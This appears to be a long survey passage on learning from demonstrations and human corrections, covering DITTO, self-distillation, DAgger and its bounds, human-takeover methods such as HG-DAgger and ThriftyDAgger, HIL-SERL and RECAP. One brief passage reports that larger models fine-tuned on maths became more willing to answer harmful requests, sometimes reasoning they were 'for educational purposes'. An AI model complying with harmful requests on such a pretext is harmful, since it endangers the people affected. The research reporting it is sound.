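Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on emails, blog posts and news articles by 20 authors, with seven examples per author. GPT-4 judged which method's output sounded most like the author. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons on average, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples won about 65%. When the researchers generated all the model's answers at the start of training, instead of generating fresh ones during it, the win rate on emails and blog posts fell from 70% to 57%.

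In a second test, 16 people wrote four example emails each and later chose between outputs without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 69% of the time, ordinary fine-tuning 56%, and GPT-4 with prompts the participants had refined themselves 47%. The participants conveyed their style better through examples than through instructions, even though many of them were doctoral students used to writing prompts.

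One of the researchers also labelled 500 pairs of outputs to see how many comparisons would match four demonstrations, but even 500 were not enough. Comparisons between the original model's outputs did not help, because none of those outputs was close to what the researcher wanted. This is only one person's data, but it fits the earlier point that a demonstration can go beyond the outputs available to compare.

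DITTO's central assumption suits personal style, where the user is the authority. On a maths problem, the model's answer could easily be better than the user's, and DITTO would then train the model to give worse answers. DITTO's narrow training also caused some forgetting. Models that had learned an author's style sometimes refused to write programs, with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code."

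### Self-distillation from demonstrations

A capable language model can often follow an example in its prompt without any training. Shenfeld and colleagues use this ability to make the model its own teacher. The student sees only a question $x$ and writes an answer $y$. The teacher is a copy of the model that also sees a demonstration $c$, and it gives the probability of each token in the student's answer. Training reduces

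$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x, c)}\right]$$

which is the KL divergence between the student $\pi_\theta$ and the teacher $\pi$. If seeing the demonstration makes part of an answer twice as probable, training pushes the student towards it. If the demonstration makes it less probable, training pushes the student away. (In practice, the researchers got better results by swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence, while still using answers that the student had written.)

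This is also a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The reward is how much the demonstration raises an answer's log-probability, so the method doesn't need a separate reward model. It depends on the teacher inferring the point of the demonstration without copying it word for word. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model succeeded 42% of the time alone and 100% of the time with a demonstration, but the demonstration contained the answer. More usefully, the teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, and a smaller change generally means less forgetting.

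The researchers also taught a 7-billion-parameter model about natural disasters that happened after its pretraining. It answered 89% of direct questions entirely correctly after self-distillation and 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On indirect questions that required the new facts, the scores were 98% and 80%. Self-distillation takes about four times as long as fine-tuning and needs a model that learns well from examples. On science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with fine-tuning, while a 14-billion-parameter model scored seven points higher with self-distillation.

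Later papers vary this method. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) trains the student on the demonstrated answers instead of its own. At each token, the student learns to match the teacher's full range of plausible next tokens rather than only the one the demonstrator used. This also beat ordinary fine-tuning on new tasks and generally caused less forgetting. *HINT-WAM* (2026) adapts on-policy self-distillation to robots, whose continuous movements need a different way of comparing student and teacher. In *World Model Self-Distillation* (2026), an automated judge rated a student above its demonstrator once the researchers combined self-distillation with reinforcement learning.

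### When reinforcement learning beats supervised fine-tuning

The slogan of this debate, "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", comes from Chu and colleagues (2025). SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes their experiments with an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. Fine-tuned models did well on problems like those in training but poorly when the rules or images changed. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better after such changes, but they still needed some fine-tuning before reinforcement learning so that they would follow instructions and answer in a consistent format.

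More recent experiments suggest that the fine-tuned models often had too little training or the wrong data. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 worked maths solutions. After one pass through the data, its maths had improved a lot but some other skills had declined. After eight passes, its score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44% to 63%, although it had trained only on maths. With lower-quality solutions, however, the science score fell to 38%.

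Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, noticed that earlier comparisons typically gave reinforcement learning eight attempts at each question but gave fine-tuning only one correct answer. When they gave both methods the same number of attempts, about 138,000 in total, fine-tuning generalised about as well as reinforcement learning, even though some 98,000 of those attempts had reached wrong answers. This was perhaps because many of the wrong attempts still contained useful steps. With the best mixture of data, fine-tuning generalised better than reinforcement learning.

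But 90% of that mixture came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that a model can learn by imitation what another model discovered by trial and error, but it doesn't show that imitation can replace trial and error. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) also defends fine-tuning, and notes that reinforcement learning often stalls on hard problems unless good demonstrations come first. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that starting with demonstrations helps weak models most and can harm strong ones. It adds that some apparent improvements over simply fine-tuning and then applying reinforcement learning came from software bugs.

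In the experiments by Ren, Hou and their colleagues, other models wrote the demonstrations and programs could check the answers. Their results are therefore good evidence about the two training methods, but much weaker evidence about whether a person should write an answer or compare two.

### What examples leave out

An example shows what to do but not why, so a learner may copy the wrong part of it. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical questions whose example answers omitted the working. This had the unintended effect of training the model to reason less. Its answers became about 30% shorter, and its accuracy fell from 31% to 24%. Self-distillation on the same examples raised accuracy to 44%, because the teacher reasoned as usual before answering.

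Ren and colleagues saw something similar in small models, which copied the length of the worked solutions but not the checking and backtracking that made the solutions useful. Larger models did pick up those habits, but they also became more willing to answer harmful requests, sometimes reasoning that a request was "for educational purposes". The maths examples contained nothing about harmful requests. Anthropic has tested one possible remedy, which is to give reasons along with the examples.

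Plain copying also limits the policy to the demonstrator's level of skill. The loss is lowest when the policy behaves exactly as the demonstrator does, mistakes included, so choosing a better action that the demonstrator never took does not lower it. To surpass the demonstrator, a learner needs some other signal of quality, such as a reward, a comparison or a checkable answer.

### When judging is easier than doing

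Demonstrations require someone who can perform the task, either directly or through the robot's controls. Bıyık says in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that adapting a general-purpose robot to a new task usually takes hundreds of high-quality demonstrations by remote control, which is impractical for most people at home. Many of them could still watch two attempts at loading a dishwasher and choose the better one.

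Swamy and colleagues argue that a similar asymmetry helps to explain why RLHF works. In a summarisation experiment, they found that using a reward model to rank the policy's fresh outputs gave better summaries than training the policy directly on the comparisons, with the same data, starting model and training algorithm. In theory, the two approaches should work equally well, because a reward model can't add any information to the comparisons it was trained on. They suggest that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one, so a network can learn it from fewer examples, and the reward model then narrows the search for a good policy. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out the best summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. They also found evidence against several rival explanations, though they don't claim to have ruled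 them out.

Judging loses its advantage when checking an answer takes as much work as producing it. A rater can't tell whether a summary is accurate without reading the original post, and may have to redo a long calculation to find the error in it. Bıyık notes that people judging robots have to watch several complete movements before they can choose, and that each choice gives the robot less information than a demonstration would, so the robot may need many more choices. Some things are hard to see from outside, such as how tightly a robot is gripping an egg. A user who wants a short email in their own style may find it quicker to write an example than to read pairs of drafts that are all wrong.

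## Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

Someone who demonstrates good driving stays near the middle of the road. A learner trained by behaviour cloning therefore gets many examples of driving in the middle and almost none of steering back from the edge. Once it drifts, each error can take it further from the situations the demonstrations covered. In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the learner drives and the expert says what the learner should have done at each point.

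### How small mistakes add up

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger and set out the classical analysis of the problem. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy. If the learner disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert reaches, then

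$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

$T$ appears squared because one mistake can spoil every later step. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives an informal version of the argument, in which the learner is completely lost after its first mistake. It has $T$ chances to make that mistake, and an early one spoils nearly $T$ steps. With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the bound allows an extra cost of 10, and the informal argument gives an average of about 4.9. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the extra cost would be 0.1. Ross and colleagues point out that in some tasks the cost does grow with the square of $T$, so a better proof based on the same error rate couldn't remove the square.

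The bound is better if $\epsilon$ measures the learner's errors in the situations the learner itself reaches. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$. The proof starts with the learner acting at every step, then replaces it with the expert one step at a time, beginning with the last. Each replacement changes the cost only when the two would have acted differently, which has an average probability of $\epsilon$, and then by at most $u$. With $u = 1$ and the same numbers as before, the bound is 0.1.

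The bound depends heavily on $u$, which is small if the expert could quickly correct the mistake, as when a car has drifted slightly out of its lane. If the car has gone over a cliff, $u$ can be nearly as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives an example in which recovery takes $k$ steps. The extra cost can then be on the order of $T^2\epsilon$ for cloning and $kT\epsilon$ for DAgger. If recovery is impossible, every method can do as badly as cloning.

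### The DAgger procedure

In its simplest form, DAgger works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording. This is ordinary behaviour cloning.
2. The learner performs the task with its current policy, and the program records every situation it reaches.
3. For each of those situations, the expert gives the action that they would have taken.
4. The program adds these labelled situations to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
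5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds. The policy that does best in a final check is the result.

The expert's answers don't change what happens during the run. If the learner steers left and the expert would have steered right, the car still goes left, and the learner later trains on the label "right" for that moment. The training is the same supervised learning as in behaviour cloning, except that the situations come from the learner's policy instead of the expert's, which makes the data on-policy.

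The expert can also choose some of the actions in early rounds, with a share that falls towards zero as training continues. This stops a poor early policy from filling the dataset with situations that a better policy would never reach.

After about $uT$ rounds, Ross and colleagues prove that at least one of the policies $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single policy available to the learner could have achieved on the situations from all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a remainder that doesn't grow with $T$. The proof assumes unlimited data in each round and a strongly convex (bowl-shaped) loss function, which simple linear models can have but deep networks generally don't.

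The contrast between 10 and 0.1 therefore needs some care, because the remainder could easily be larger than 0.1, although further rounds shrink it. The two error rates also refer to different situations. DAgger's learner has to imitate the expert both on the road and in the ditch, so a simple policy may have a higher error rate than it would on clean demonstrations.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

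Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A person supplied the correct steering for each image. The learner, a linear model, chose a steering angle five times a second from an image of 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images.

Behaviour cloning didn't improve as the expert drove more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never after fifteen. With SMILe, an earlier method that picks at random among the policies from different rounds, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after twenty rounds.

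In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could see the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of each move. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped well before reaching them, so its demonstrations never showed what to do when standing next to one. DAgger's learner got stuck too, but the planner labelled those situations with the correct action, and the learner learned to jump. It travelled an average distance of 2,980 on stages about 4,250 long. Letting the planner take half the actions in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on raised this slightly, to 3,030. Reducing the planner's share much more gradually slowed learning.

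The third test was reading handwritten words one letter at a time. A model that looked at each letter separately got 82% of the letters right. Giving it the previous letter as a clue raised this to 83.6%, but the clue was always correct in training and was the model's own guess in use. DAgger trained the model with its own guesses as clues and reached 85.5%. A language model trained only on people's writing has the same mismatch, because it continues from its own words when someone uses it.

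These experiments show that the drift happens and that labels on the learner's own situations can correct it. They provide less evidence about human teachers, because only the kart experiment used one. In the handwriting test, the correct letters were already in the dataset.

### Whether asking the expert is necessary

The classical bound on the learner's losses is lower by a factor of about $T/u$ when it can question the expert than when it only clones the expert. But the bound for cloning is an upper bound, so cloning may lose less than it allows, and later theory has narrowed the gap considerably.

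Rajaraman and colleagues asked how well any method could do with a given amount of data. For a task with $|\mathcal{S}|$ possible situations and $N$ recorded attempts, they proved that the worst-case loss is at least on the order of

$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,T^2}{N}$$

even if the learner can ask the expert about every situation it reaches. A task twice as long can therefore need four times as many attempts. Some situations won't come up in any of the $N$ attempts, and there the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where its own actions would lead. The proof builds a task in which a wrong guess in such a situation is disastrous. Behaviour cloning already achieves this rate when the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, so DAgger can't improve on it in the worst case.

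Most tasks aren't the worst case. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) describes a later proof by Rajaraman and others that DAgger reduces $T^2$ to $uT$ when mistakes are recoverable. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) shows that a learner can also reduce $T^2$ to $T^{1.5}$ without asking the expert about its mistakes, using only recorded demonstrations and knowledge of how its environment responds to actions. For example, a driver who has left the road and knows how steering moves the car can plan a way back without being shown how to recover from that spot.

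Foster, Block and Misra (2024) made a more direct challenge in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, which analyses cloning with the logarithmic loss used in supervised fine-tuning. This loss adds up over an attempt, so training on it controls whole sequences of behaviour, and a policy that reproduces whole sequences well has little opportunity to drift. They proved that with this loss the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to $T$, as it does for DAgger on recoverable tasks, and that in general no method of asking the expert can do better.

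The result requires that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, that the expert acts consistently, and that one rule applies at every step. If each step needs its own rule, as it can in Rajaraman and colleagues' setting, the gap to the expert again grows with the square of the task's length, and asking the expert questions can still help in some tasks. Foster and colleagues also tested cloning on a simulated walking body and an Atari game. After adjusting for the size of the rewards, they found that the gap didn't widen with longer tasks. They think interaction probably does help in practice, but that the usual theory is too coarse to explain its benefits.

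Real systems fail to meet the first condition more often than the others. The kart's linear model, for example, probably could not represent everything a human driver does.

### When the learner cannot copy the expert

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) argues that interaction is useful because it lets the learner rely on a simpler description of the task. The expert's value function gives the total reward to expect from taking a given action in a given situation and then behaving as the expert does. It can be much simpler than the expert's policy. Suppose two corridors lead to an exit equally quickly, and the expert chooses between them by some complicated habit. A policy that copies the expert has to include the habit, while the value function only has to rate the corridors equally.

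Their algorithm, OVI, works through the task one step at a time, without using any rewards. For each step, it runs the learner up to that point and asks the expert for an action in each situation reached. It then alternates between finding the value function, among those the learner can represent, that most favours the expert's actions over the learner's, and shifting the learner's policy towards the actions to which this function assigns high values. If the learner ends up close to the expert even under the least favourable function, it must also be close under the true one.

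Viano and colleagues also prove that recorded demonstrations can't generally replace access to the expert. Even with only two candidate value functions, a learner without that access may need more demonstrations as the number of situations grows. It may choose an action as good as the expert's that leads somewhere the expert never went, where the demonstrations don't show what to do next.

They tested this on four small simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a two-part arm and landing a spacecraft. The experts were neural networks with two layers of 64 units. The learners also had two layers, with between 2 and 64 units in each. Methods that used fixed data were trained on ten expert attempts, and interactive methods used ten rounds of expert labels on the learner's attempts. The researchers ran each test with 50 random seeds.

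Cloning and DAgger did well when the learner's network had 64 units but got worse as it shrank, while OVI still performed well with only two units. A method that used value functions without interaction generally got worse faster than OVI. Asking the expert was therefore not enough on its own, because DAgger still trained the learner to copy a policy that its network was too small to represent. Value functions mattered more for the pole and the two-part arm, and interaction mattered more for the pendulum and the spacecraft.

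No people took part in the experiment. The expert was a trained network, which, unlike a person, answers instantly and doesn't tire. The researchers tuned each method on the full-size learner and kept those settings for the smaller ones, which may have suited some methods better than others. They also tested a simplified OVI with one policy for the whole task, whereas their main proof covers a separate policy for each step. They leave open whether OVI is useful for language models.

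An expert can also be impossible to copy because it knows more than the learner. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, trained policies to assign arriving patients to doctors, with optimisation programs as the experts. DAgger helped mainly when the expert had full information, including about patients who had not yet arrived. When the expert lacked this information, one batch of demonstrations already worked well. This is a single case study, but it fits the Mario result, where the planner could see far more of the game than the learner.

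### A stronger language model as the expert

On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models, with a stronger model in place of the human expert. Training reduces the same KL divergence as self-distillation from demonstrations, but the teacher is a separate model and doesn't need a demonstration in its prompt. For each token in the student's answer, the natural logarithm of the student's probability divided by the teacher's is added to a total. If the student gave a token a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 6%, that token adds about 2.3, and training makes it less likely. If the teacher gives it 90% instead, the token subtracts about 0.4.

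The student therefore gets a signal for every token, whereas RLHF usually gives one score per answer. The signal measures only agreement with the teacher, so people's preferences affect the student through whatever training the teacher had.

On-policy distillation averages the divergence over the student's answers, which matters when the student is much weaker than the teacher. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers penalises the student for missing any kind of answer the teacher gives, including those beyond the student's abilities. On-policy distillation mainly penalises answers that the student gives and the teacher wouldn't, so a small model can settle on a few approaches it can manage.

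In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They used reinforcement learning to turn a small model into an expert at maths problems or at Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, and trained fresh copies of the original model to imitate it. Because the expert started as the same model, the students could certainly represent its policy. Students given ordinary fine-tuning on the expert's answers matched the expert, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. This is what Foster and colleagues' theory predicts.

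When the examples came from a source that the student couldn't fully imitate, such as a far larger model, fine-tuning fell well short. Zhang and colleagues didn't test on-policy distillation from such a source in this comparison, so their results don't show that distillation would have closed the gap. Their argument that distillation can help is a proof for a simplified setting in which the whole answer counts as one action. Errors can't accumulate over a single step, so any advantage there must come from the mismatch between student and teacher. The proof also assumes that wherever the teacher's preferences differ from the true reward, the student can't copy the difference.

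Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) ran a test on longer tasks in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to fix bugs in real software projects, using a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher. At each turn, a random draw decided whether the student or the teacher would act, and the teacher's share of turns fell as training went on. Whichever model acted, the teacher's action was used as the training label.

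| Training method | Bugs fixed, 4-billion model | Bugs fixed, 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's work | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger with mixed turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

These scores are on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of bug fixing. Li and colleagues attribute distillation's weaker results to its early training, when a weak student soon goes wrong on a long task and the teacher ends up grading attempts that can no longer succeed. In DAgger, the teacher takes some of the turns, so more attempts reach a useful stage. DAgger also needs only the teacher's text, so it works with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

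Li and colleagues also measured drift directly. They let the 4-billion-parameter student work by itself and calculated how far its choices were from the teacher's in the situations it reached. For the fine-tuned student, this divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training, then rose to about 0.126. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. This is good evidence that training only on the teacher's work left a gap. But the teacher was much larger than the students, so some of the improvement could come from the mismatch that Zhang and colleagues describe.

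### The difficulty of labelling someone else's driving

A teacher model can easily label thousands of situations. With a human expert, DAgger, unlike behaviour cloning, requires the expert to come back after every round of training and steer a kart that doesn't respond. This may be a greater difficulty than the number of labels. At five images a second, fifteen laps of the kart track take about 50 minutes of steering, and behaviour cloning would need just as many labels for the same number of laps.

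People steer by turning the wheel a little, seeing how the car moves, and adjusting. When they label the learner's driving, the view changes according to the learner's steering, so they can't see whether their own correction was too large or too small. Someone watching the kart slide towards the edge might keep turning further, and the learner would then train on an exaggerated correction. Ross and colleagues' expert evidently gave good enough labels for a simple game, though the researchers didn't measure how accurate the labels were. The problem is probably worse for a robot arm, where a label might be an exact movement of several joints. It also arises in language, since choosing the next word halfway through a muddled argument can be harder than writing a new answer.

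Safety is also a concern with DAgger, because the learner has to make its mistakes before anyone can label them, and its early policies make many. The game puts a fallen kart back on the track, but a real car can't be reset that way. Foster and colleagues note that access to an expert during training "can be costly or infeasible", which helps explain why plain cloning remains common.

RLHF avoids part of this difficulty because people only have to choose between finished answers. In robotics, *CubeDAgger* (2025) describes a trend towards switching control between the learner and the expert. While in control, the expert can see what each correction does.

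## Human takeover during robot training

Takeover methods let the learner act until something goes wrong, then give a person full control. This avoids a problem with DAgger, in which a person has to label driving they don't control.

### One takeover, step by step

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, tried this with a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. HG stands for "human-gated", because a person decides who is in control. A single takeover goes as follows:

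1. The learner drives while a person watches. The program stores no training examples.
2. The car drifts towards an obstacle. The person turns the steering wheel, which gives them full control.
3. The person steers back to a safe part of the road. The program records what the learner's sensors detect at each moment, together with the person's action.
4. The person presses a button, and the learner drives again.
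5. At the end of the round, the program retrains the policy on all the data so far, as in DAgger.

Every label therefore comes from a moment when the person was actually steering. DAgger can also share control, but it picks who steers at random at each time step. Kelly and colleagues argue that people feel this as a lag in the steering and change how they drive, much as pilots tend to overcorrect when an automatic system reduces their control. In their simulations, DAgger's results became erratic in later rounds, when the learner had more control. They suspect this happened because the driver's labels had got worse.

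All the methods started with 10,000 demonstrated actions and then had five rounds of about 2,000 new labels each. HG-DAgger learned fastest in simulation. The researchers also used a real car, with a safety driver on board and simulated obstacles. In 5,000 time steps of testing, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger and behaviour cloning each had one collision, but DAgger left the road once and behaviour cloning six times. Kelly and colleagues warn that this is too little data to be conclusive.

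HG-DAgger needs someone who watches constantly and reacts quickly, and Kelly and colleagues rule it out where people can't do that. They did find a possible warning signal in how much the neural networks that made up their learner disagreed. They recorded this disagreement at each takeover and used the later takeovers to set a threshold for danger. The finished policy had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started from situations above the threshold as when it started below it.

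### When the robot asks for help

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) used a signal of this kind to let the robot call for a person. The robot asks for help when a situation is novel or risky. A situation is novel if several policies, trained on different samples of the human data, disagree about what to do. It is risky if the robot is unlikely to finish the task from there, for example because a ring has jammed against the peg it should slide over. A separate network estimates the chance of success, giving less weight to later success, and the risk is one minus this estimate.

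The person sets a budget instead of choosing thresholds. With a budget of 1%, the robot requests a takeover when novelty or risk is higher than in 99% of the situations it has encountered so far. It takes back control only when its chosen action is close to the person's and the risk is below the median, so takeovers are fairly long.

Hoque and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated robot that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. After training, the ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded by itself in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for behaviour cloning. ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person less often than HG-DAgger (0.88 times per episode against 1.49), but it used more human actions per episode (43.6 against 20.3). Part of its lead may come from having more human data.

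Whether that counts as less work depends on the cost of an interruption. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the person in an episode as

$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

where $C$ is the number of takeovers, $I$ is the number of human actions in each, and $L$ is the cost of switching to the robot and back, measured in time steps. On the averages above, the burden is $0.88L + 43.6$ for ThriftyDAgger and $1.49L + 20.3$ for HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger is then less work only if each switch costs more than about 38 time steps, in episodes of at most 175. But the formula leaves out the time a person spends watching, and a robot that asks for help saves most of that.

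The saving matters most when one person supervises several robots. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. Under HG-DAgger, they watched all three and chose when to step in, and the robots completed 5.1 insertions on average. Under ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 with slightly fewer human actions, and participants played a memory game between requests for help. In a test with a single surgical robot routing a cable, the two methods were nearly even. ThriftyDAgger succeeded 12 times out of 15 and HG-DAgger 10.

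### Three uses for the same takeover

Suppose a robot drifts left for ten steps while inserting a plug. A person takes over, moves it right for five steps and lets go, and the robot finishes the job.

HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger train the policy to copy only the five human actions from this attempt. The policy learns how to recover, but gets no training signal that the drift was a mistake.

A learner can also treat the takeover as evaluative feedback on the ten steps before it, since the person would presumably have left a competent robot alone. This feedback discourages drifting left, but it doesn't show what to do instead or which of the ten steps was the mistake.

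Reinforcement learning can use every step, whether the robot or the person took it, along with the final success. It estimates how much reward follows each action, then shifts the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates, including some that the person never took. The person's movements can therefore be clumsy, provided they bring the robot somewhere useful. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ReF-HIL* that when a person rescues an attempt, its success can raise the estimated value of the errors that led to the takeover.

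### Turning one takeover into several preferences

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) combines copying a person's actions with learning from their judgement. A program predicts where a simulated car will go over the next ten steps, about a second, if it repeats its current action. It shows this path on screen as a row of dots, and the person takes over if the dots lead to a crash.

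Say the car is driving straight on and the person steers left. The program assumes that the person would also prefer steering left to driving straight at each of the next few predicted positions. With a horizon of four, one human action produces four preference labels, all about places that the car has not yet reached. For each label, training reduces

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(a^+ \mid s) - \beta \log \pi(a^- \mid s)\big)$$

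where $s$ is the predicted situation, $a^+$ is the person's action, $a^-$ is the learner's action, and $\pi$ is the policy. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a fixed setting, here 0.1. The loss falls as the policy comes to favour the person's action over its own. This is close to DPO without the reference model. The policy also trains by ordinary cloning on the actions the person really took.

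The labels are guesses, and they get less reliable further ahead. Steering left may be correct now, but steering left half a second later may send the car off the road. However, if the horizon is too short, the labels don't cover the most dangerous positions. A horizon of four worked best in the driving test.

When real people took over the controls during training, the policy completed 76% of test drives after 10,000 time steps of training, 2,900 of them driven by people. The training took 12 minutes. ThriftyDAgger reached 45% with 3,200 human-driven steps.

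Cai and colleagues then replaced the person with a trained network to find out which parts of the method mattered. The full method reached 81%, cloning alone 42%, and the preference labels alone 4%. Copying the expert's action at the predicted positions, without contrasting it with the learner's, reached only 36%, so the contrast seems to have made the extra labels useful. All of these tests were in simulation, and they don't show how well the method works on a physical robot.

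### HIL-SERL: corrections within reinforcement learning

HIL-SERL, short for Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning, makes more use of trial and error. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used it to teach real robot arms tasks such as fitting computer parts and assembling furniture.

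Training starts with a success detector, a classifier that uses camera images to tell whether the task is finished. To collect data for it, an operator moves the robot by remote control for about five minutes, which typically yields 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished task. The trained classifier is generally more than 95% accurate. It then supplies the reward, which is positive when the task is complete and zero otherwise. The operator also records 20 to 30 demonstrations.

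The program stores its experience in two replay buffers. One starts with the demonstrations, and the other collects everything that happens during training. When the operator takes over with a 3D mouse, the human actions go into both buffers, while the robot's own actions go only into the second. Each training batch draws equally from the two, so human actions still make up at least half of each batch after the robot has practised for hours.

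From these batches, a network called the critic learns $Q(s, a)$, the reward to expect from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Training moves this estimate towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation, $a'$ is the policy's action there, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. The policy then shifts towards actions with higher estimates.

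The discount also makes the robot faster, because an earlier success is worth more. Imitation provides no comparable incentive to work faster than the teacher. For inserting a memory card, $\gamma$ was 0.97 and the robot chose ten actions a second. If success earns a reward of 1, a success after 4.8 seconds, the HIL-SERL policy's average time, is worth about 0.23 at the start of the attempt. A success after 8.3 seconds, the average for a policy that learned the same task by HG-DAgger, is worth about 0.08.

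Takeovers are frequent and long at first, then become shorter and rarer, and the rate eventually falls to zero. Luo, Xu and colleagues advise operators not to keep carrying the robot all the way to success, because this inflates the critic's estimates and can make training unstable. They report the following results, among others:

| Task | HIL-SERL training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
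|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |
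| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% |

Each success rate comes from 100 attempts. For the first six tasks, the imitation policy was trained with HG-DAgger, using as many episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of takeovers. For the last two, it was trained with plain behavior cloning, from 50 and 200 demonstrations respectively, because takeovers are impractical during such quick movements. HIL-SERL learned the Jenga task from demonstrations and practice alone.

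Extra tests on three tasks help separate the effects of corrections and reinforcement learning. On the memory card task, HG-DAgger, which used corrections but no reinforcement learning, succeeded 29% of the time. Reinforcement learning with 200 demonstrations and no corrections reached 48%, and HIL-SERL, which used both corrections and reinforcement learning, reached 100%. On the dashboard task, the corresponding figures were 41%, 0% and 100%. The best results on these two tasks required both corrections and reinforcement learning. On the object-flipping task, however, reinforcement learning succeeded every time without corrections. Reinforcement learning with neither demonstrations nor corrections never succeeded at any of the three tasks.

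Luo, Xu and colleagues explain the combination with a map of the positions the robot visited while inserting the memory card. Over time, its attempts formed a funnel that led from many starting positions to the slot. The robot learned roughly where the path lay from human input and learned through practice how to return to it from nearby. The positions visited under HG-DAgger stayed more scattered.

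The perfect scores apply to narrow conditions. The robot learned each task from scratch, and its starting position varied by only a few centimetres. The researchers didn't test it in unstructured surroundings, and they are unsure whether the method would work for much longer tasks.

### RECAP: improving a general-purpose robot model

The company Physical Intelligence applied a similar mixture to a much larger model. π*0.6 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) starts with a vision-language-action model, which produces movements from camera images and a written instruction. The company had pretrained this model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. The paper's method, RECAP, then improves the model on a particular job, such as making espresso.

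The robot first attempts the job many times. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and an operator watches some attempts and takes over to correct mistakes. A value function then learns from all the data to predict how many steps remain before success. The reward is −1 for each step, 0 for finishing successfully, and a large negative number for failing.

The value function makes it possible to judge individual actions. The advantage of an action measures whether the next 50 steps went better than expected:

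$$A_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{t+49} + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

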